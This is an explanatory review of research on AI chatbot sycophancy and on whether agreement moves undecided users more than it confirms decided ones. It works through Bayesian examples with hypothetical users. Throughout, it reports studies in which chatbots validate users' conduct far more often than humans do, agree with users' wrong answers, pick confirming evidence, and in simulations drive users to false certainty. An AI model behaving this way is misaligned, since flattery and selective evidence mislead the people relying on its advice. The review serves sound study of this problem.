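# Whether AI agreement shifts undecided users more than it confirms decided ones

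## What the question asks

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often side with their users. They praise users' plans, accept their accounts of quarrels and tell them that their opinions make sense. Researchers have measured this tendency in many models and, more recently, have run experiments on how it affects users. One question is whether a chatbot's agreement moves undecided people into a view more than it makes decided people surer of theirs.

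Suppose Ruth and Colin are each thinking of quitting their jobs. Ruth leans slightly towards it and would say there's a 60% chance that quitting is the right decision. Colin would say 95%. Each describes their situation to a chatbot, which tells them both that they're right and it's time to go.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew on a sample of a million conversations with the company's chatbot. It reports that roughly 6% of users' conversations sought personal guidance, and that about a quarter of those concerned work and careers. One of the company's examples of a bad reply is a chatbot telling someone that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call".

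### What the chatbot is doing

The reply to Ruth and Colin is an example of *agreement*, which means that the AI says or implies that the user's stated position is right. Agreement is often implied. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that models rarely write that the user is "right" and tend to express the judgment in neutral, academic-sounding language. One user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model called the behaviour unconventional and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

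*Affirmation* is a wider category that includes praise and emotional validation as well as agreement. A chatbot that tells Ruth her frustration makes sense has affirmed her without taking a position on whether she should quit. A chatbot can even affirm people while contradicting them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, give the example of a user who confesses to having done something wrong and is told that it was the right thing for them. Agreement can also come without warmth. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, imagine a user who likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge to be bad. The model agrees if it says flatly that it likes the poem, but not if it says that it sees the appeal and still calls the poem flawed.

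*Sycophancy* is affirmation that the AI gives because the user holds a view, not because the evidence supports it. The same reply can be honest or sycophantic. Suppose Colin has mentioned a signed offer from a better employer, and the chatbot would advise anyone with that offer to leave. Then "you're right" is an honest answer. If the chatbot would have said "you're right" just as readily had Colin leaned towards staying, the answer is sycophantic, even if leaving turns out well for him. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy similarly. Its definition does not require a factual error, and does not count politeness, warmth or genuine agreement alone as sycophancy.

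*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that researchers have used "sycophancy" to mean agreeing with false claims, endorsing someone's conduct in a private conflict, or merely failing to question how a user frames a problem. Two studies of sycophancy may therefore have given their participants quite different things to read.

Ruth sees only one conversation and can't find out what the chatbot would have written had she leaned the other way. Being told "you're right" therefore probably affects her the same way whether or not the reply was sycophantic, so the question is about agreement in general. Sycophancy becomes relevant when someone asks whether the effect is bad, since a nudge towards the better-supported option may do Ruth no harm.

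### What the users bring

Ruth and Colin differ in *attitude certainty*, which is how sure a person is of a view. *Attitude extremity* is how far the view lies from the neutral midpoint of a scale, such as one from "staying is far better" to "leaving is far better". Colin could be almost sure that leaving is slightly better, while Ruth might suspect that leaving would transform her life but have little confidence that she is right. A study that records only how strongly people favour something cannot distinguish certainty from extremity.

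Colin is a *decided user* because he held his position with high certainty before the AI replied. Ruth is an *undecided user* because she leans one way with low certainty. In everyday speech, people also use "undecided" for those who are not much like Ruth.

Ruth's 60% is based on a vague sense that it is time for a change and no strong reason against it. Someone else could reach the same 60% with strong reasons on both sides, such as a manager she cannot stand and a father whose care her salary pays for. Psychologists call this state *ambivalence* and distinguish it from low certainty. In *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, Luttrell, Petty and Briñol study how ambivalence and certainty together affect whether opinions last. Earlier research had found mixed support for either one as a predictor.

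A torn person who leans even slightly still counts as undecided, and a chatbot can agree with that lean, but the effect may differ from the effect on Ruth. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) reports three experiments comparing people who became more certain of a one-sided attitude with people who became more certain of an ambivalent one. Extra certainty did not always strengthen the attitude. The paper proposes that certainty amplifies whatever effect the attitude already has, which in a torn person could well be conflict. An average over "undecided users" that mixes weak leaners with torn ones might therefore describe neither group.

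Then there are people *without a view*. Imagine someone who has had a bad month at work, has never considered leaving, and asks the chatbot what to do. She has given it no position, so it has nothing to agree with. If it answers that she should quit, it has advanced a position of its own and invited her to adopt it. That is persuasion. The difference follows from the definitions: *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) characterises sycophancy as a tendency to align with users' *prior* beliefs, and she has none on the matter. (A torn person whose reasons balance exactly is in a similar position. The chatbot can agree with each of her reasons, but it cannot agree with a choice she has not begun to make.)

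An experiment in which a chatbot talks people without opinions into having one shows that AI can persuade, but it doesn't show how agreement affects hesitant people. If researchers count people without opinions as undecided, they may attribute the effects of persuasion to agreement.

Some studies make this mistake hard to avoid. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked about 1,500 people which way they were leaning on a series of decisions, such as how much money to send to a stranger, before some of them talked to a chatbot. Participants had to pick one of two options even if they had no view, so their answers cannot distinguish a person without a view from Ruth. They cannot distinguish Ruth from Colin either, since both would press the same button. The leanings were still informative on average, since they significantly predicted the final choice in 29 of the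 30 tasks among participants who never talked to a chatbot about the task.

In real conversations, agreement is hard to separate from further persuasion. A chatbot that tells Ruth she is right will usually add reasons, and some of them will be new to her. Those new reasons could persuade even someone who had no lean. A chatbot may also sound as if it agrees while it argues for something else, by telling Ruth that she is right to want more from her work and that this is why she should stay. *The AI's Poker Face* raises this possibility and warns that users may not recognise it as influence. A study meant to isolate the effect of agreement has to control what else the reply contains.

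### Two outcomes without a common measure

The question has Ruth *shifting* and Colin being *confirmed*, and these are different kinds of event.

A *shift* is a change in what the user believes or chooses, measured against a comparison group. The comparison is needed because Ruth might have quit anyway. Suppose 40 of 100 people like her would quit within a month without using a chatbot. If 50 quit after reading "you're right", the shift is the extra 10. This number can't be calculated from transcripts alone. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see what Claude wrote to people seeking guidance, but not whether it changed anyone's mind.

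The size of the shift also depends on what the comparison group did. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* compares an affirming AI with a neutral one that presents several perspectives and takes no side, and two of its studies add an AI that challenges the user. Comparing the affirming AI only with the challenging one would combine the effects of agreement and disagreement, so a researcher could not tell how much of the difference came from each.

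*Confirmation* is a rise in certainty about a position that the user keeps. After the conversation, Colin still plans to quit, and his certainty has risen from 95% to 98%.

Using the numbers above, comparing Ruth's shift with Colin's confirmation means comparing ten extra resignations per hundred people with three extra points of certainty. These are different units, so we can't directly say which is larger. The categories also overlap. If Ruth moves from 60% to 70%, the ten points count as a shift because her belief has changed, and as confirmation because she has become surer of a lean she already had.

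Position and certainty do not always move together. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, talking to the chatbot drew the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with no conversation. Participants' confidence that they had made the best decision also rose, by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations. Because their choices had moved away from their first leanings on average, much of the added confidence may have attached to a different choice, which is not confirmation by the definition above. Someone who saw only the confidence scores might wrongly conclude that the chatbot had hardened people in their views.

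Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, asked participants for their opinion and their confidence separately, before and after a chat about a policy topic. They compared several versions of one chatbot, including a *default model* with no added instruction to be more or less agreeable. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, but people who talked to a version told to put accuracy before agreement had greater odds of losing confidence than people who talked to the default model. A survey with only the opinion question would have missed that difference.

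So the question can't be answered without a measure that applies to both Ruth and Colin. One option is to measure what they do. Agreement can hardly change what Colin does, because nearly everyone in his position was about to quit already, so almost any effect on Ruth will be larger. Another option is to ask both of them, before and after, how likely it is that quitting is right. This can detect an increase in Colin's certainty that may become visible only later, when his sister tries to talk him out of quitting, because greater certainty generally makes a one-sided attitude more resistant to persuasion. Even then, which of them changed more can depend on the scale. Ruth's move from 60% to 70% is larger in points than Colin's move from 95% to 98%, but hers removes only a quarter of her remaining doubt, while his removes more than half.

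### Why the answer matters

Chatbots affirm people so often that a modest difference between Ruth and Colin could add up. For *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) took 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had blamed the writer in every case. In spring 2026 the researchers submitted the posts to the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, which validated the writer 89–96% of the time, depending on the chatbot.

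That figure measures affirmation, and it is probably too high. An AI model scored the replies and found validation in 72 of a sample of 100, while two people who checked the same sample found it in 63 and 58. Validation also doesn't imply agreement. Isley and colleagues had a model rewrite critical human comments on posts of this kind in a more receptive tone. The rewrites kept the original verdict about 98% of the time but still scored as more sycophantic on measures that included validation. Many of the validating replies that Klem and Peters collected may also have gently told the writer that they were at fault.

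A rate like this, or an average effect, doesn't show which users the affirmation changes. Cheng and colleagues found that affirming replies left people more convinced, on average, that they were in the right, but the same average could arise if people like Ruth became much more convinced and people like Colin didn't change, or the reverse. If the effect depends on how sure people were beforehand, prior certainty is what statisticians call a *moderator*, a variable that the size of an effect depends on.

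If agreement mostly sways people like Ruth, a chatbot that agrees too readily is making decisions for people who came to it because they were undecided, and some will resign from jobs they would otherwise have kept. If it mostly affects people like Colin, fewer decisions change, but those who are wrong become harder to persuade, whether by friends or by evidence.

The review *Attitude Strength* reports that recent research suggests some persuasion techniques may work better on strong attitudes than on weak ones. Scholars had long assumed that virtually every technique would work better on weak attitudes, and the same reasoning makes Ruth seem the easier target. Agreement could plausibly be an exception, because Colin does not have to give anything up to accept it.

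## What the arithmetic of belief predicts

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. People don't follow it exactly, but it gives precise predictions for Ruth and Colin that researchers can compare with what real users do.

The rule is easiest to apply to *odds*, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A person's new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls this version the odds ratio rule.

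For Ruth and Colin, the claim is that quitting is the right decision, and the evidence is the chatbot's "you're right". Suppose the chatbot gives that answer to 90% of users who are right and 30% of users who are wrong, which makes the likelihood ratio 3. Suppose too that Ruth has wavered, and her belief that quitting is right has dropped from 60% to 55%. Her odds are 55/45, or about 1.22, and the chatbot's reply triples them to 3.67. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability, so Ruth ends at 3.67/4.67, or 78.6%. Colin starts at 95%, which is odds of 19. The reply triples them to 57, so he ends at 57/58, or 98.3%.

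### Who moved further

In percentage points, Ruth moved about seven times as far as Colin. On two other reasonable measures she did not move further at all.

| | Ruth | Colin |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the reply | 55% | 95% |
| Belief after the reply | 78.6% | 98.3% |
| Rise in percentage points | 23.6 | 3.3 |
| Rise in log-odds | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Share of remaining doubt removed | 52% | 66% |

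*Log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. Tripling the odds adds ln 3, or about 1.10, to the log-odds wherever a person starts, so equally strong evidence moves everyone by the same amount on this scale. The last row compares each person's doubt before and after the reply. Ruth's fell from 45% to 21.4%, and Colin's from 5% to 1.7%.

The pattern holds for starting beliefs other than 55% and 95%. With a likelihood ratio of 3, someone who barely leans towards a claim gains about 25 percentage points of confidence and loses about half of their doubt. For people who start out surer, the gain in points shrinks towards zero, while the share of doubt they lose rises towards two thirds.

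Philosophers have long disagreed about how to measure the support evidence gives to a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation lists defenders of all three measures in the table, as well as philosophers who think different measures capture different things. Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007), in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, introduced the measure based on remaining doubt. They divided each of seven older measures by the value it would reach if the evidence proved the claim, and got the same measure every time. They also constructed four cases that eight existing measures ranked in eight different orders, so the choice of measure can matter a great deal.

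Percentage points may be a poor measure of how strong evidence seems to people. Mangiarulo, Pighin and colleagues (2021) used a measure based on the likelihood ratio because earlier experiments had found that it captured people's untrained judgments. Rusconi et al. cite similar support for the measure of remaining doubt. So if a researcher asked Ruth and Colin how much the reply had strengthened their views, they might report similar effects, or Colin might report the larger one.

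Log-odds are more useful than percentage points for testing whether prior certainty matters. Ruth will gain more points than Colin even if both treat the reply the same way, so a gap in points alone isn't evidence that hesitant people are more suggestible. A gap in log-odds would mean that one of them gave the reply more weight.

The equal gains in the table follow from assuming a likelihood ratio of 3 for both users, and that assumption could easily be wrong. The chatbot's agreement is weaker evidence for Colin if the chatbot agrees more readily with people who sound sure, or if he reached 95% by weighing the same considerations it repeats. In either case, a perfectly rational Colin would move less than Ruth even in log-odds.

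### Small changes that cross a line

The effect of a change in belief on someone's behaviour depends on how sure they need to be before they act or stop checking. Suppose Ruth will hand in her notice once she is 70% sure she should leave. Colin passed 70% long ago, but he still plans to ring a friend who used to work for his prospective employer, and he'll stop checking once he is 97% sure. If a chatbot's reply takes both of them past their thresholds, Ruth resigns and Colin doesn't ring his friend.

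A count of resignations would miss the effect on Colin, but the call might have been his last chance to discover a problem, so his 3.3-point gain could harm him as much as Ruth's 23.6-point gain harmed her. A large gain can also leave behavior unchanged. If Ruth's threshold for resigning were 80%, she would still gain 23.6 points but stay in her job.

Ruth's 70% line can be crossed from a wider range of starting beliefs. A likelihood ratio of 3 lifts anyone who starts between about 44% and 70% over that line, but only those who start between about 91.5% and 97% over the 97% line. Agreement could still lead more people to stop checking than to resign if most people who consult chatbots have nearly made up their minds. Whether they have can't be worked out from Bayes' rule.

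### Agreeing on a number

On a yes-or-no question, a single probability shows both which way Ruth leans and how sure she is. When people estimate a quantity, their estimate and their certainty can vary independently.

Suppose Ruth and Colin each think their savings would last 200 days without a salary. Ruth is guessing, with a standard deviation of 20 days, so she sees roughly a two-in-three chance that the true figure is between 180 and 220. Colin has been through his bank statements, and his standard deviation is 5 days. Each of them gives the chatbot the details of their spending, and it also estimates 200 days, with a standard deviation of 10 days.

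If the uncertainties are bell-shaped and the chatbot's errors are independent of the user's, Bayes' rule amounts to adding *precisions*, where a precision is one divided by the square of the standard deviation. Ruth's precision is 1/400 and the chatbot's is 1/100, which add up to 1/80, so her standard deviation falls from 20 days to 8.9. Adding the chatbot's 1/100 to Colin's precision of 1/25 gives 1/20, so his standard deviation falls from 5 days to 4.5.

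The chatbot's agreement confirms Ruth's and Colin's estimates without shifting them. It confirms Ruth's far more, reducing her standard deviation by 55% and Colin's by 11%. Had the chatbot said 230 days, Ruth would have moved to 224 and Colin to 206.

On the yes-or-no question, Colin lost the larger share of doubt. Even if participants reason perfectly, an experimenter who asks for numbers could therefore find that agreement mostly confirms the undecided, while one who asks yes-or-no questions finds that it mostly confirms the decided, and both could be right.

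### An adviser who agrees too easily

These calculations assume the chatbot can tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well. The likelihood ratio works as it does for a medical test, where it is the share of ill people who test positive divided by the share of healthy people who do. A positive result means little if most healthy people also test positive.

Suppose the chatbot still agrees with 90% of users who are right, but now also agrees with 80% of those who are wrong. The likelihood ratio drops from 3 to 1.125, so agreement should move Ruth from 55% to only 57.9%, and Colin from 95% to 95.5%. Ruth would need nine or ten independent replies to justify the same increase in confidence as one reply did when the ratio was 3. Disagreement would be stronger evidence. The chatbot disagrees with 10% of users who are right and 20% of those who are wrong, so disagreement should halve her odds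 and lower her confidence from 55% to 37.9%.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites tests in which Wang and colleagues (2025) told models which answer the user believed to be correct. When the user's answer was wrong, models from seven families agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%). At the average rate, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1.57, even if a model agrees with every user who is right. One "you're right" from such a model should leave Ruth below 66%. Treating a chatbot's approval like a friend's would also be a mistake, since Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

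If Ruth and Colin discount the chatbot equally, their gains in log-odds stay equal. If they fail to discount it, Ruth makes the larger error, at least in percentage points. Treating a likelihood ratio of 1.125 as 3 leaves her about 21 points surer than she should be, while the same mistake leaves Colin less than 3 points too sure.

### When the chatbot picks the evidence

When a chatbot gives reasons for agreeing, it may choose them to fit what the person has said. Batista and Griffiths model this with a user who reasons by Bayes' rule and tells the chatbot one of several hypotheses, chosen at random but weighted toward those the user believes more strongly. An impartial chatbot would reply with a fresh example from the real world, and after enough examples the user would converge on the truth. The sycophantic chatbot replies with an example generated as if the user's hypothesis were true,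 which the user mistakes for one from the real world.

If 1,000 people start at Ruth's 55%, then under the model's rules 550 of them tell the chatbot that they should quit and 450 that they should stay. Suppose each person then gets one piece of evidence, with a three-in-four chance that it favours the side they named. 525 people see evidence for quitting and rise to 78.6%, while 475 see evidence for staying and fall to 28.9%. The average is still 55%.

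Batista and Griffiths prove that users' average belief stays the same whatever the hypotheses and the evidence. Across all users, each piece of evidence appears exactly as often as their own beliefs led them to expect, so as a group they learn nothing. But a person who keeps getting examples based on the same hypothesis grows steadily more confident in it, whether or not it is true. The average can therefore hide a large effect. In the example, it stays at 55% although every person's belief has moved by more than 20 percentage points.

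To test the model, the researchers adapted a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. They showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and asked for the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but the example also fits narrower guesses such as "numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated their best guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Between rounds, an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them another set of numbers meant to fit the true rule, and the researchers varied how the agent chose that set.

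| How the agent chose the numbers | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to third round |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default model, no instruction on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| From a random list, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

The default model behaved much like the one the researchers told to confirm people's guesses. Participants who got random even numbers found the rule five times as often as those who used the default model, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Among participants who got confirming numbers, 8.4% found the rule, compared with 14.1% of those who got contradicting numbers, but that difference could be due to chance.

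The confidence scores are harder to interpret. Most of the difference between the groups comes from people losing confidence when the numbers contradicted their guesses, and the gains from confirmation were small. Participants also rated whatever guess they held at the time, so some of the added confidence may have been in a new guess. In the random group, 16.1% left before giving a final rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose guesses the agent confirmed.

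In a fifth group, the agent enthusiastically validated people's thinking but had no instruction about which numbers to show. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, twice the share among users of the default model. So the selection of examples, rather than flattery, probably kept people from the answer, and it can affect anyone who has stated a guess.

The published results compare groups and don't separate participants who began sure of their guess from those who began unsure. Batista and Griffiths suggest that the danger is greatest for someone who is uncertain or exploring a misconception, because confirming examples can create certainty from very little evidence. They leave open what would happen with political or social beliefs, where stronger starting views may be harder to move but models may also be less likely to contradict people.

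### A hundred rounds of agreement

Some people have become convinced of outlandish things after long conversations with chatbots, such as that they had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly. They simulated conversations about a claim that is either true or false. The simulated user starts out undecided, giving the claim a 50% chance of being true.

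In each round, the user names one side, again at random in proportion to their current belief. The chatbot privately draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. Some of the time it honestly reports one of them, picked at random. The rest of the time it is sycophantic and gives whatever reply most favours the side the user just named, inventing a fact if necessary. The user assumes every reply is honest, so each one multiplies or divides their odds by 1.5.

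The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. They counted how often the user reached 99% confidence in the false answer, which they treat as the point where a person might do something dangerous, such as cancelling a vaccination. This hardly ever happened with an honest chatbot. It was significantly more common when 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it happened to half of the users when all replies were. As a rough guide to real models, the paper cites an estimate that 50–70% of their replies are sycophantic.

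Invented facts alone don't explain this result. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of what the user had said, and it misled fewer people at every level. The sycophantic chatbot misleads more people because its reply shifts the user's belief, the belief shapes the user's next message, and that message determines what the chatbot confirms next.

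Under the same rules, Colin needs five more replies in favour of quitting than against it to reach 99%, while Ruth needs eleven. Ruth may never get there, because at 55% she has a 45% chance of opening with the case for staying, which the chatbot will then back. If every reply is sycophantic, she ends up sure that she should quit about 63% of the time and sure that she should stay the other 37%. Over a long conversation of this kind, agreement can therefore determine which view Ruth ends up with. Colin almost never changes sides, so agreement only makes him more certain.

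That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that users name sides at random. A real person who leans 55% toward one side probably doesn't argue for the other in nearly half of their messages. If Ruth always told the chatbot she was inclined to quit, an entirely sycophantic chatbot would push her toward quitting every time.

Chandra and colleagues tested two ways of protecting users. Restricting the chatbot to true facts made false certainty rarer, but a chatbot could still produce it by choosing which truths to mention. Warning users made false certainty much rarer, because a warned user estimates how sycophantic the chatbot is while learning about the claim and discounts its replies accordingly. False certainty was still more common than with an honest chatbot when 10–50% of replies were sycophantic, but it declined above that range because heavy sycophancy is easy to spot. Warned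 users were more vulnerable to selected truths than to invented facts, probably because selection is harder to detect.

Starting the user closer to the truth, or requiring more than 99% confidence, lowered all the rates but didn't change the pattern. Two other simplifications probably matter more. The simulated user has no source except the chatbot, and each reply contains a single fact. Real replies often include points on both sides, which may partly explain why the sycophantic chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested still drew people away from their first leanings on average.

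In a later model, weak agreement has less effect. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, track a user's log-odds over time and assume that beliefs drift back towards a resting point when nothing sustains them. The user simulated by Chandra and colleagues has no such tendency. The chatbot's echoing and the user's fondness for flattery together push the belief away from the resting point. If their combined strength is below a critical level, the belief returns to rest. Above that level, even a slight lean grows into a stable conviction that only strong outside evidence can reverse.

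With a resting point of 50% and feedback at twice the critical strength, belief in this model settles at about 90% for anyone who leans towards quitting. Ruth would climb from 55% to 90%, and Colin would slip from 95% to 90%. Without the chatbot, both would have drifted back to 50%, so agreement kept Colin's certainty from fading. A researcher who compared only their beliefs before and after would miss this and conclude that agreement had persuaded Ruth and slightly weakened Colin's conviction. To detect the effect on Colin, the researcher would have to compare him with decided people who never had the conversation.

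## What research on attitude certainty predicts

Under Bayes' rule, certainty summarizes the evidence a person has. Psychologists who study attitudes treat it as closer to a feeling, a judgement about one's own opinion that can rise or fall while the opinion stays the same. Much of their research concerns what happens when someone attacks a view, so their findings predict the effects of agreement only indirectly.

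### What certainty does to an opinion

An *attitude* is a person's evaluation of something, such as a job, a politician or a restaurant. In *An Amplification Perspective on Attitude Certainty*, Tormala and Clarkson (2009) imagine two customers who like a new restaurant equally, but one is surer of that opinion than the other. On the standard view, the surer customer will be harder to put off, will probably still like the restaurant next year, and is more likely to go back.

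The link to behaviour shows up even when liking stays constant. In an experiment that Rucker and Dubois presented at the same symposium, people read messages about a hotel that left them with equally favourable opinions but different levels of certainty. Those who were more certain reported stronger intentions to buy. The evidence that attitudes held with certainty last longer is weaker. Luttrell and colleagues cite two older studies that found surer opinions to be more stable and another that didn't.

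Agreement gives Colin nothing to resist, so the standard view predicts little about the moment of agreement. It predicts more about the following week, when it should be harder to change the mind of anyone the reply has made more certain. It doesn't predict whether Ruth or Colin gains more certainty from the reply.

Some of Colin's certainty may have little to do with his job. Therapy Toronto's *Study looks at what predicts certainty when it comes to newly formed opinions*, a repost of a University at Buffalo press release, describes research suggesting that a general disposition predicts how sure people are, even of opinions they have only just formed. So people who start out sure may differ in temperament from people who start out unsure. Researchers who only compare how the two groups respond to a chatbot could mistake an effect of temperament for an effect of certainty.

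### Knowing what you think and thinking you're right

Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker (2007), in *Unpacking attitude certainty*, divide certainty into two parts. *Clarity* is the sense of knowing what one's attitude is, and *correctness* is the sense that the attitude is right. Ruth could lack either. She may be unable to tell whether she wants to leave or is just tired, or she may know that she wants to leave but suspect that leaving would be foolish.

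Their first experiment used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which questionnaire answers rise and fall together, and the results supported treating clarity and correctness as separate. Two more experiments showed that the two can have different causes. Niedbala, Hohman and Elleby (2018) write in *When i'm right you're wrong* that repeating an attitude to yourself makes it clearer, while learning that most other people agree with you makes it seem more correct.

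A chatbot's "you're right" should therefore mainly raise a user's sense of correctness, although agreement from one chatbot may count for less than agreement from a majority. The conversation could also raise clarity, even without agreement. To get advice, Ruth has to write down what she thinks, perhaps several times in different words, and that alone may make her surer. If an experiment compared people who chatted with people who did nothing, this gain would look like an effect of the chatbot's agreement. The comparison group also needs to state its views, to a chatbot that doesn't take sides.

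The division also affects how much surer a decided user can become. Colin might have known for a year that he wants to leave while his whole family told him he was wrong. He would be clear about what he wants but less sure that he is correct, so the first agreement he hears could matter a lot to him. If all his colleagues were leaving too, further agreement would add little. Both versions of Colin could get the same score on a survey whose only question is "how certain are you?"

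A stronger sense of correctness may also change how people treat those who disagree. In the first two data sets of *Attitude Certainty and Conflict Style*, people who thought their attitude was the right one to have tended to send more competitive messages in a disagreement. Clarity didn't predict this. Niedbala and colleagues connect correctness with anger towards people on the other side. So agreement could harm Colin without changing his plan, if it leads him to argue with his sister when he might have listened.

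### Confidence in one's own reasons

People can also be certain of the individual thoughts behind an opinion. In 2002 the psychologists Richard Petty, Pablo Briñol and Zakary Tormala proposed the *self-validation hypothesis*, which is that people give more weight to thoughts they feel confident about. Anything that makes someone more confident in a thought such as "my manager will never change" makes that thought count for more in their overall view, even if it adds no new information.

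In *Self‐Validation of Cognitive Responses to Advertisements*, Briñol, Petty and Tormala (2004) tested the idea in two studies of adverts. An advert worked better when people became more confident in their positive thoughts about it, and worse when they became more confident in their negative thoughts. The type of product made no difference. In *Self-Validation Theory*, Briñol, Petty and colleagues (2023) apply the theory to performance, which confidence can also raise or lower. The people who proposed the hypothesis ran these tests, so the results are less reassuring than the same results from an independent team would be.

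The timing of a chatbot's agreement seems suited to this effect. Researchers expect validation to happen when something gives a person confidence after they have done their thinking, and a chatbot replies after the user has typed out their reasons.

A third user, Joan, helps show who should be most affected. She also leans 60% towards quitting, but is torn between escaping her manager and paying for her father's care. The hypothesis doesn't come with a formula, but a simple sum can illustrate it. The sum counts each reason for leaving as +1 and each reason for staying as −1, weighted by the person's confidence in that reason. We assume that hearing "you're right to quit" halves the gap between the person's confidence in each reason for leaving and full confidence, which is 1.

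| | Reasons for leaving | Reasons for staying | Confidence in each reason | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Joan | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Colin | 5 | 0 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Ruth moves little because she has only one reason for the chatbot to validate. Colin has five, but he moves little because he already trusts them. Joan moves three times as far as either because she has several half-trusted reasons for leaving, and the reply strengthens those but not her reasons for staying. If the chatbot had told her that *all* her concerns were sound, her total would have risen only to 0.75, the same as Ruth's.

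Under this hypothesis, agreement could also backfire. A user may announce a plan while thinking mostly about what could go wrong. If the chatbot tells them to trust their own judgement, they could give more weight to the worries they didn't mention.

### When certainty loosens a view

The standard view, the *crystallization hypothesis*, is that certainty always makes an attitude stronger. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty*, by Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker, instead proposes the *amplification hypothesis*, that certainty amplifies an attitude's existing effect. One-sided attitudes tend to resist persuasion, and certainty makes them more resistant. But ambivalent attitudes tend to give way, so certainty should make them easier to change.

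A person can be certain of an ambivalent attitude. Luttrell and colleagues give the example of someone who has spent a long time weighing the pros and cons and is sure that both sides have merit.

Tormala and Clarkson describe three experiments on amplification. In the first, participants read information about a stranger that was either one-sided or a mixture of good and bad. It came from a source with either high or low credibility, and the credible source left people more certain of their impressions. Everyone then read a persuasive message about the same stranger. People with one-sided impressions changed their minds more when they were less certain, while people with mixed impressions changed their minds more when they were more certain.

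The second experiment found the same reversal with reviews of a new department store. A credible source might do more than make people certain, so it helps that the third experiment instead used a task that primed participants with feelings of confidence or doubt. It also measured a different outcome, how likely people thought they were to shop at the store. Greater certainty brought intentions closer to attitudes when the reviews had been one-sided, but moved them further apart when the reviews had been mixed.

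Luttrell and colleagues suggest why this might happen. A person with a mixed attitude has only some of the considerations in mind at any one time, and certainty makes those seem valid. Joan is sure on Monday, after a row with her manager, that she should leave, but after visiting her father on Tuesday she is sure that she should stay. If she trusted her reactions less, her view would change less. Certainty might also motivate her to settle the conflict by looking for more information, which would expose her to more influence.

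The same researchers tested the idea outside the laboratory with a telephone survey of registered voters in Florida. In early 1999, interviewers asked people whether they were pro-choice or pro-life, how mixed their feelings about abortion were, and whether they thought their views were "absolutely correct". In June they asked for people's positions again. Of the 418 people whose answers could be compared, a quarter gave a different answer, including 41 who switched sides.

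Among voters with relatively unmixed feelings about abortion, each extra point on the five-point certainty scale went with about 31% lower odds of changing their answer. Among those with relatively mixed feelings, each extra point went with about 13% higher odds, but this could easily be due to chance. Three earlier studies of college students, on organic food, alcohol and the politician Mitt Romney, had found a clear reversal, with greater certainty going with less stable attitudes when feelings were mixed. The evidence is therefore fairly consistent that certainty stabilises mixed attitudes less than unmixed ones, and less consistent that it destabilises them. Abortion was a hard test because most people's views on it rarely change and the survey could detect only changes from one answer category to another.

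The wording of the question matters for studies of chatbot users. The pattern appeared when researchers asked voters how *mixed* their feelings were, but disappeared when they asked about feeling *torn*. People can hold reasons on both sides without finding it unpleasant, and the mixture, rather than the discomfort, seems to interact with certainty. A question about certainty also can't replace one about ambivalence, because although voters with more mixed feelings tended to be less certain, the correlation was only −0.34.

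This complicates the prediction that undecided people move most. Suppose a chatbot makes both Ruth and Joan more certain. Ruth should be harder to talk out of quitting, while Joan may be easier to persuade in either direction, depending on who speaks to her next. Shifts in opposite directions could cancel out in an average over undecided users.

The effect on Joan probably depends on what the chatbot affirms. If it agrees that she should quit, it strengthens one set of reasons and may leave her with a one-sided attitude, which further certainty would then make harder to change. If it tells her that she has understood her situation well and that the choice is difficult, she could become more certain while still feeling ambivalent. The amplification experiments resemble this second case, because participants became surer of a mixed impression before anyone tried to persuade them.

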